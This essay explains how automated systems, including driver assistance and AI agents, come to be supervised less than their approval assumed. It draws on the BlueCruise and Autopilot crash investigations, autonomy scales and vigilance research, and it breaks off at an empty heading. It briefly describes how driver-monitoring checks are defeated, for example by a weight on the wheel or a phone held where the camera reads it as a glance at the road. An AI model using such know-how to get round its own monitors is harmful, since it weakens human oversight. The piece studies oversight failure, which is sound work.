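# How automated systems come to be used with more autonomy than their approval assumed

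## Autonomy levels and what an approval assumes

An automated system that could hurt someone usually goes into use on the assumption that a person will supervise it. The machine does part of a task and sometimes gets it wrong, and the person notices enough of the errors for the combination to be acceptably safe. A car that steers itself along a highway depends on a driver who watches the road. Software that recommends a treatment depends on a clinician who checks the recommendation, and an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little guidance, often depends on a user who approves its actions. Engineers and regulators describe these divisions of work with scales of autonomy levels, which set out what the person is supposed to do. After some months with the system, people may supervise it differently, without anyone having decided that they should.

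### A supervised system in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system. BlueCruise keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed on certain highways, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The owner's manual makes drivers "responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times". A Honda CR-V was stopped in the lane ahead. Neither the Mustang's driver nor the car braked, and the Mustang hit the Honda and killed its driver.

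The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, recovered the car's recordings. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, where directions to a charging station would have appeared. He looked at the road for one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. He looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. A camera on the steering column tracked his eyes for distraction, but its software classed him as attentive because any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more restarted the five-second countdown to a warning.

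Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because at long range a sign or a bridge can look like a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. The manual does not mention this limit, and the driver may not have known how much depended on his attention. Automatic emergency braking works separately, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary car at night and at that speed. Stopping for the Honda therefore depended almost entirely on the driver.

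*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that a regulator or maker used to judge a system acceptable for use. The *assured level* is the degree of autonomy, and so the human role, that the assurance assumed. The *effective level* is the degree of autonomy with which people actually use the system. *Level drift* occurs when the effective level rises above the assured level without a new approval. A *reclassification*, by contrast, is a formal decision to put a system at another level or in another regulatory class. BlueCruise's assured level requires the driver to watch the road all the time, but for the last half-minute on Interstate 10 the effective level was higher, because the driver looked up mainly when the car prompted him.

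The NTSB traced the distraction to over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than its performance justifies. In an ordinary car, a driver who keeps looking away soon drifts out of the lane or closes on the car in front, and either tends to bring the driver's eyes back to the road. With BlueCruise on, the car stays in its lane and nothing seems to happen. Automation may not be the only explanation, since people also look at navigation screens in cars without it, and the Honda may have been standing in a traffic lane because its own driver was very drunk. One crash cannot show how common the pattern is, but this one shows that the supervision assumed in the safety argument can lapse while every component works as its maker intended.

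That is also why level drift needs a separate name from *model drift*, a more familiar term in machine learning. Model drift is a change in a system's accuracy, for instance because patients or roads no longer resemble those in its training data. The San Antonio car was running its factory software, BlueCruise 1.0, and its failure to respond fell within the limits Ford described, so tracking only BlueCruise's accuracy would have shown no change.

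The two kinds of drift can run in opposite directions. Drivers learn from experience which situations a system handles without them, such as a straight road with little traffic, and the NTSB warns that this familiarity may lead them to disengage. A more accurate system gives drivers more of that experience. Monitoring for model drift can therefore show falling error rates while the effective level of autonomy rises.

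### Three ways of classifying autonomy

The best-known scale comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The current edition of its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from no automation to full automation. The levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which the previous edition (2018) lists as steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task doesn't include deciding where to go and when. A further duty, the fallback, is to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe state when the system fails or the car leaves its *operational design domain*, the conditions such as road type or weather in which the system is designed to work.

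| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
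| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

Level 4 features work only under limited conditions, while Level 5 features have no such limits. The levels apply to features rather than cars, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip, depending on what the driver has switched on. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system in both its hands-on and hands-free modes. The industry sometimes sells hands-free Level 2 systems as "Level 2+".

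The important break in the table is between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road from the driver. Tellis, in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a set of slides on the work of six carmakers including Ford, called it a "bright line". Up to Level 2 the driver has to detect and respond to objects and events, while at Level 3 the driver has to detect and respond to the system's alerts. In one example from the slides, a traffic-jam feature comes upon a disabled vehicle in the road. A Level 2 version need not recognise the obstacle, because the driver is there to do it. A Level 3 version has to sense everything relevant within its domain and detect when it is approaching the edge of that domain, early enough to warn a driver who has not been watching. Tellis noted that how to bring such a driver back still "requires invention".

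By comparison, the driver in the San Antonio crash seems to have been in something close to the Level 3 role, in a car with Level 2 sensing. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, and neither warning escalated, which suggests that he looked up in response. Both alerts were about where he was looking, and the data investigators recovered contain no alert about the Honda.

US law on clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors and nurses, applies a test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis of the advice, rather than a scale of autonomy levels.

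No classification of autonomy for AI agents has the standing that J3016 has for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. It illustrates them with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and task (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same at every level, so that only the user's role changes.

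- **Operator (Level 1).** The user plans and runs the work. The agent helps on request, with search terms, summaries or code completions.
- **Collaborator (Level 2).** User and agent share out a plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.
- **Consultant (Level 3).** The agent plans and executes. It comes to the user for preferences and expertise, and the user can ask for changes but may have no way to take control directly.
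- **Approver (Level 4).** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed alone, because it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- **Observer (Level 5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. There is no other way to intervene.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability and agency, which people often confuse with it. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step. Agency, as they use the term, depends largely on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The distinction matters for drift because an agent's effective level of autonomy can rise while its tools and skills stay the same.

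Their discussion of Level 4 contains an example. One of the open questions they list is how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention to what they approve. A user who accepts every request is mostly an observer, but could still refuse the next one, whereas a Level 5 agent never makes requests for approval. An agent's effective level, unlike its assured level, can therefore be somewhere between two levels on the scale.

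### A label fixed by design

None of these schemes is based on what people actually do. J3016 defines a "role" as the one expected from the design of the system, "not necessarily" the person's actual performance. SAE International gives the example of a driver who fails to monitor the road while a Level 1 cruise control is on, but "still has the role of driver". Feng and colleagues likewise define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate" without user involvement, and the carmakers' slides categorise features by the driver's role "in proper usage". The American test for clinical software depends on whether the clinician *can* review the basis of the advice, which is also a property of the product. The label therefore never reflects level drift, and the Mach-E was still a Level 2 car when its driver was not watching the road.

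There are good reasons to assign a level by design rather than by how the driver behaves. A maker controls its design and can answer for it, and an engineer can establish the level before the first car is sold. If the level followed behaviour, a driver who stopped watching the road would turn a Level 2 car into a Level 3 car, and could then point out that at Level 3 watching the road is the system's job. Two identical cars would belong to different classes. The purposes that SAE International set out in 2018 include clarifying the driver's role and settling which systems a law covers, and they require a label that doesn't change with the driver's behaviour. The same edition describes the taxonomy as "descriptive and informative rather than normative". It imposes no requirements and does not certify that a Level 2 system is safe.

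Problems start when other people rely on the label. A safety argument for a Level 2 system assumes, among other things, that the driver is attentive. When drivers stop paying attention, that assumption is false, even though the system is still correctly labelled Level 2. The NTSB found that makers' expectations of how drivers will use such systems "frequently diverge considerably" from what drivers do. The US Department of Transportation has issued four versions of a policy on automated vehicles, all focused on Levels 3 to 5, so a Level 2 system that its owners treat as Level 3 falls outside the guidance written for the way they use it. In the flow chart that Tellis presented for assigning levels, the designer decides whether a feature requires supervision. A maker who would prefer to stay below Level 3 therefore has a reason to say that it does, and under the design rule that answer remains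 correct however people go on to drive.

These objections weigh against using the label as evidence about supervision, but they give little reason to change how SAE International assigns it. A level that changed with each driver's habits would be useless for the jobs the standard does well. A separate measure of supervision, taken during actual use, is needed alongside the level.

Some recent frameworks partly address this problem. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil decides what its AI agents may do. Reviewers first assess what an agent is technically capable of, which sets a ceiling. They then choose an allowed level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions, and who would answer for a failure. The company runs a highly capable data-engineering agent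 at a deliberately lower allowed level. The allowed level is close to what "assured level" means here, and the informal names for its steps, from "hands on" through "eyes on" to "mind off", describe human roles. But besides capability and permission, the scheme has no third term for the case in which the allowed level is "eyes on" and the person responsible has stopped paying attention.

Aviation approval gives more weight to the human operator. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies automation by task rather than by aircraft. Automation is *assistive* when it helps a pilot do the task, *supervised* when it does the task while the pilot watches, *alternative* when it needs no watching but leaves some conditions to the pilot, and *autonomous* when the pilot has no means of doing the task. An approval has to address the system,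 the pilot's role and qualifications, and the operating environment together. The FAA also states that automated designs rest on assumptions about pilots and conditions, that designers struggle to anticipate the variety of real operations, and that more automation increases the potential for over-reliance. Pilots must be trained and examined before they take up the supervisory role, whereas drivers can use BlueCruise with an ordinary licence and a subscription.

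### Who gives the assurance

The word "approval" covers three different arrangements. In the European Union, a public authority approves a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it, and regulators in many countries do the same for many medical devices. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. For most AI agents, the approval is the developer's decision to release the product, though a company that deploys an agent may add its own authorisation, as ExxonMobil does.

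The arrangement determines where, and sometimes whether, one can find the assured level. When it published its findings on BlueCruise, the NTSB (2026) pointed out that the United States has no federal performance standards for Level 2 systems. Ford's self-certification therefore had no rule about supervision to refer to, and readers have to infer the human role that Ford assumed from the manual and the car's design. An EU approval produces a file on the system, but outsiders may not be able to read it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance is sealed. Often the best public evidence is the maker's statement of *intended use*, which covers the purpose, users and conditions for which it offers the system (EU law uses the term "intended purpose"). Makers may state there that a person supervises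 the system, but they rarely state how many of its errors that person has to catch for the safety argument to hold.

### How the effective level rises

Level drift happens in three ways. The first is over-reliance, in which the product stays the same but the user supervises it less, as on Interstate 10. The second is updates, often called *feature creep*, in which the maker adds functions without changing the product's original classification, so the user supervises a system that does more than the one the original assurance covered. The third is integration, in which somebody connects the system to a larger one and its output goes to a machine instead of to a person, as the assurance had assumed.

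Integration is the hardest of the three to detect from a system's autonomy label. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the request, "human or AI". In their example, a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. The medical agent can therefore be correctly classified as Level 4 even if the approver of its consequential actions is another program.

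## How weaker supervision changes the approved risk

However the effective level rises, people end up stopping fewer of the system's errors. Two numbers describe the effect. The first, *p*, is the share of the system's outputs that contain an error capable of doing harm. An output might be a recommendation, an action by an agent or a minute of driving. The second, *c*, is the *catch rate*, the share of those errors that the supervising person notices and corrects in time. The person misses the remaining share, 1 − c, so harmful errors get through at a rate of

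p(1 − c).

Suppose a system errs once in 1,000 outputs and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors. In 10,000 outputs, the system makes ten errors. The supervisor catches nine, and one does harm. If the supervisor grows less attentive and catches only 50%, five errors do harm. The risk is then five times the approved level, although the system is as accurate as before.

If the supervisor's attention does not recover, only a better system can bring the risk back down. With p′ and c′ for the new values, the risk stays within the approved limit as long as p′(1 − c′) is no greater than p(1 − c), which means that

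p′ ≤ p(1 − c) / (1 − c′).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.001 × 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The system must therefore err no more than once in 5,000 outputs, which requires a fivefold improvement.

| Catch rate | Harmful errors per 10,000 outputs, system unchanged | System error rate that would restore the approved risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as approved) | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
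| 50% | 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

A drop in the supervisor's catch rate increases the risk proportionally more when the rate starts high. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the risk, while a fall from 50% to 40% adds only a fifth. Assurances that assume a nearly perfect supervisor are therefore the most fragile, since a fall from 99% to 90% multiplies the risk by ten.

The catch rate has to be measured on this system's own errors, not taken from how well people do the task in general. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards working with an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. But if the assistant also misses everything the researcher misses, because the same hazards are hard for both, they both miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone.

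The catch rate can also fall while the supervisor is as attentive as ever. Suppose eight of the ten errors in 10,000 outputs are glaring and two are subtle, and the supervisor catches all the glaring ones and half the subtle ones, or nine out of ten. The maker then fixes every glaring error. The system now makes only two errors in 10,000 outputs and the supervisor catches one of them, so the catch rate has dropped to 50% and one harmful error still gets through. The system makes a fifth as many errors but is no safer, because the maker fixed only errors that the supervisor was already catching.

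### Why people catch fewer of the rarer errors

In practice, attention tends to fall as well. A more accurate system leaves its supervisor fewer errors to find. Someone who reviews 20 outputs a working day and catches 90% of the errors will find one about every 11 weeks if the system errs once in 1,000 outputs. At one error in 5,000, the wait is more than a year. Every check in between takes time and turns up nothing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some said they checked less for this reason. One had examined the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The interviewees also checked more when the stakes were high, so checking less was at least partly a choice about where to spend effort.

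Experiments on visual search show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported this effect in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed (1 − c in the terms used above) rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later demonstrations with luggage, mammograms and driving hazards.

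A person may miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings (low *sensitivity*) or because they want more evidence before answering "present" (a stricter *criterion*). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see which changes when targets become rare. The criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the change in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from zero.

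A change of criterion alone can produce the fall in the worked example. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of errors and wrongly queries 10% of correct outputs. If their sensitivity stays the same but they raise their criterion until they catch only 50% of errors, then under the standard signal-detection model they wrongly query about 0.5% of correct outputs. Over 10,000 outputs containing ten errors, they miss five errors instead of one and raise about 50 false alarms instead of about 1,000. This is a sensible adjustment for someone who minds a false alarm as much as a miss, but a bad one where a false alarm wastes a minute and a miss kills someone.

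Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that an "absent" answer was right, so people learn to expect no target. A driver whose car handles one bend after another learns much the same thing. The review cites an experiment on road hazards in which the effect appeared only when participants received feedback. The true effect is probably smaller than the pooled figure. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and the reviewers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

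In most of those experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, far more often than the one error in 1,000 of the worked example. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used millions of trials from a smartphone game where players search X-rayed luggage for illegal items. Of the 78 items, 30 appeared in less than 0.15% of trials. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. With a catch rate of 27%, the example system would let through about seven harmful errors in 10,000 outputs instead of one. The 27% figure does not apply directly to that system, because the players had nothing at stake and were also looking for more common items.

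People may miss rare targets because they respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they correct many of their misses when they can change their last answer. If so, a well-placed undo button would recover much of the lost catch rate. Later researchers have had less success reducing these misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

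Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Those with rare targets missed a larger share of them and reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, rarity added little to predicting who would miss a target. They conclude, more cautiously, that rarity works largely through mind wandering but probably has some direct effect too. The participants received no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found the smaller change of criterion under that condition,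 so the two results may describe different situations rather than contradict each other.

Psychologists who studied factory control rooms had seen the attention problem decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used wartime and post-war research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms to detect unlikely faults, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarms fail. Plants often required operators to keep a written log so that they would look at the instruments, but this helped less than managers hoped because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a user who has to click "approve" at every step an AI agent takes may do so without noticing what they are approving.

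Supervision weakens further when the supervisor has other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and distinguished *complacency*, over-reliance when monitoring a system, from *automation bias*, over-reliance when making decisions with its advice. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for the person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. This matters for approval because people buy automation in large part to free themselves or their staff for other work, but a test of the supervisor's performance may give the supervisor nothing else to do.

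Finally, supervisors lose skill, which affects whether they can correct an error after noticing it. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills deteriorate without use, so even an experienced operator may lack the skill to take over after a long time spent monitoring. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. They may also know less about the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but a monitor who has to act within seconds has had no such preparation. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described the same loss in programming: "my coding skills are getting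 rusty because I generate everything from AI."

Bainbridge argues from examples and reports no experiment of her own, but later measurements support this part of her argument. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but left people worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. Bainbridge had already concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training, although buyers usually expect the opposite.

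### Why nobody notices

A user who now checks only some outputs will probably see nothing go wrong. At the approved rate of one harmful error in 10,000 outputs, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 outputs is about 90%. If the catch rate falls to 50%, that chance is still about 61%, so most users whose supervision has lapsed this far will have seen no harmful errors. Each unchecked output that turns out well looks like evidence that the check was unnecessary, but it shows only that this output was correct, which was 99.9% likely anyway. Across 1,000 such users, the expected number of harmful errors rises from 100 to 500, but no single user sees that total.

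The maker's figures can even improve while the risk grows. A maker that counts the errors its users correct is measuring p × c. In the example, that count falls from nine per 10,000 outputs to five when users' attention lapses. An engineer who used corrections to estimate the error rate would conclude that it had nearly halved.

People also can't tell from their own confidence whether they have missed an error. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that passed the study's hidden checks on the code. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, though they readily spotted faulty code when the failure was visible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's work. Users found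 errors faster and felt surer of their judgements, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general explanation of why such changes keep going in one direction. He pictured people at work as moving inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes out of business beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push away from the first edge by asking for more output, and workers push away from the second by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures drive behaviour towards the third. People notice the first two edges every day, through budgets and tiredness, but they often discover the third only by crossing it. Supervising an automated system fits this picture because checking takes effort and slows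 the work, and whoever skips a check benefits at once.

In the computer simulation described in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, pressure for performance produced the drift Rasmussen described. That shows his account is coherent, but a simulation built on his assumptions can't show how often real organisations behave this way. Rasmussen also warned against reading too much into broken rules. People never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident an investigator can always find one that somebody broke. A driver who glanced at a navigation screen before a crash departed from the manual, but nearly every driver does the same on journeys that end safely. The approved risk depends on whether drivers as a group still catch the share of errors that the assurance assumed.

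In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer who studied organisations, attributed the accident partly to what he called *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Several groups had drifted separately. Helicopter and fighter crews, for instance, had come to use different radio frequencies in the same zone. Each group's habits suited its own daily work and did no visible harm for nearly three years. They became dangerous when the groups had to coordinate and each assumed that the others still followed the original rules. A maker makes the same assumption when it designs the next version of a system for the attentive user described in the manual. Snook and Rasmussen both reasoned backwards from accidents, though,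 so it is hard to know how much drift of this kind ends harmlessly.

### When less checking is safer

Some drift probably does reduce risk. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguished *misuse* of automation, relying on it too much, from *disuse*, relying on it too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

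*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect perfection and judge each mistake harshly. If a sceptical new user checks everything twice and then checks less after a few months, the later habit may better match the aid's actual reliability.

Checking can also do harm. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. More fundamentally, she argues that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person asked to judge the computer's decisions has "an impossible task".

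To include this, let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly changes into harmful ones. The total risk is then

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f.

Even a small f matters, because nearly all outputs are correct to begin with. A supervisor who catches 90% of errors but spoils one correct output in 1,000 leaves about 11 harmful outputs in 10,000. With no supervisor at all there would be ten. When supervision slackens, both c and f tend to fall, and with an unchanged system the total risk goes down if

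(1 − p)(f − f′) > p(c − c′).

Drift lowers the risk only if it reduces the harm the supervisor causes by more than it reduces the harm the supervisor prevents. In the worked example, the drop from 90% to 50% lets through four more errors per 10,000 outputs, so the supervisor would also have to spoil at least about four fewer correct outputs. This treats both kinds of harm as equally serious. If they are not, each needs a weight. If the system has improved in the meantime and f is negligible, the earlier condition applies, that p′ is below p(1 − c)/(1 − c′).

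This condition is easiest to meet when the system is much better at the task than its supervisor and the supervisor tends to override it. It is hardest to meet when the supervisor intervenes almost only to stop something obviously dangerous. For example, a driver who brakes for a stationary car prevents a crash and rarely makes the system's driving worse.

Even when the condition holds, the original argument no longer justifies the assurance. It assumed that the system errs no more than once in 1,000 outputs and that a person catches nine errors in ten, and the second assumption is now false. The risk may still be within the approved level because the system has improved, but showing this takes much more evidence about the system itself. To be 95% confident that errors are no more frequent than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials in a row without an error. If nobody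 is checking any longer, the system alone has to meet the approved rate of 1 in 10,000, and the tester needs about 30,000 such trials. A maker who ran only the first test doesn't know whether the product is still as safe as the one it approved, even if things have gone well since.

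## Drivers who stop supervising driver assistance

The fullest record of drivers who stopped supervising a Level 2 system concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In June 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of Autopilot (EA22002) that grew out of an earlier inquiry into crashes at emergency scenes. By the time NHTSA closed the analysis in April 2024, it covered about two million cars.

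### The Autopilot crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators used the cars' video, data logs and event data recorders, which store speed, braking and steering from just before an impact. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some.

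NHTSA excluded about half of the crashes, for example because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. One group consists of 145 crashes in which the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. Another consists of 111 in which the driver had turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. In SAE terms, the car had dropped from Level 2 to Level 1, but the driver still behaved as if it were at Level 2.

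In the largest group, 211 cars drove into a vehicle, person or object in their path, and 14 people died. Investigators studied 143 of these crashes in detail, and in 109 they could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those 109 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. Only eight hazards came into view less than two seconds before impact.

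Investigators could also reconstruct what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered away that late or not at all. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

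These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement, which the car uses to check whether someone is supervising it. NHTSA found the same pattern of drivers reacting late or not at all across all versions of Tesla's hardware, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

Crash files can't show how often drivers catch the hazards that the system misses, because they leave out every hazard that a driver dealt with in time. If Autopilot users met 1,000 situations that the system could not handle and 211 of them ended in a frontal crash, the drivers caught 79%, but if they met 100,000, the drivers caught 99.8%. Nobody outside Tesla knows which is closer, and Tesla may not know either, since gaps in the data its cars send back leave even the number of crashes uncertain. NHTSA therefore also looked at the circumstances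 of each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did, rather than rest its finding on a comparison of crash rates between makers.

The braking figures have a related weakness. A driver who brakes in good time usually avoids the crash, so any collection of crashes will include many drivers who didn't, with or without automation. The visibility figures are better evidence because they rule out that most of the hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to react. But drivers also hit plainly visible things in ordinary cars, and EA22002 includes no matching analysis of manual driving. It shows that supervision failed in these cases and that Tesla's check didn't detect the failure, but not how much of the failure Autopilot caused.

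### How engagement checks work

A car can't measure attention directly, so carmakers measure behavior that usually accompanies it. The older method senses torque, the small twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. In the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise, a visual warning appears after 15 seconds without torque, and more urgent alerts follow. The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking. BlueCruise divides the driver's surroundings into zones and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the front windscreen. After five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning, in most cases with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back, the system adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it, according to the NTSB.

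For years, Tesla's Autopilot relied on torque on the steering wheel to check that drivers were supervising it. Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers who studied Autopilot drivers' glances contrasted this with eye and head tracking, which is more closely linked to attention, according to CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot*. A driver can easily rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and some drivers hang a weight on the wheel to produce the same signal. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found that where Autopilot drivers looked was unrelated to whether their hands were on the wheel. Some drivers mostly kept their hands on the wheel, and others mostly kept them off. If these findings hold more widely, a torque sensor can distinguish the two groups but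 provides almost no information about whether either is watching the road.

Cameras come closer to measuring attention, but they can also miss distraction. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. It was travelling at about 72 mph where the limit was 45. The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a single image from two seconds before the impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another person sit in the same position in the same model and look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The driver had also been drinking, as Ford pointed out in a statement reported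 by Shepardson for Reuters, so the phone is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Even a camera that recognised phones would miss drivers who are watching the road but thinking about something else. The NTSB distinguishes this unintentional disengagement from deliberate misuse, as in an earlier Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, where the driver was playing a game on his phone. A warning chime may bring back the attention of a driver whose mind has wandered, but one who intends to keep playing has a reason to find out how to keep the sensor from triggering it.

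Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, already applies stricter checks. It gives its top rating only to cars that warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, and also after ten seconds of accumulated glances within any half-minute. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in the Mach-E. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at some point in his last half-minute. EU law has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA introduce a US requirement covering accumulated short glances and phones held in the line of sight.

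Tests of these systems can miss some kinds of inattention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems. In one test, the driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. Lexus's Teammate began its alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16, while seven systems took more than 15 seconds to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light. Both Ford systems met all the requirements in this part of the rating, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. But the San Antonio driver kept glancing up, and a test in which the driver looks away continuously can't reproduce that.

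### The recall and the inquiry into it

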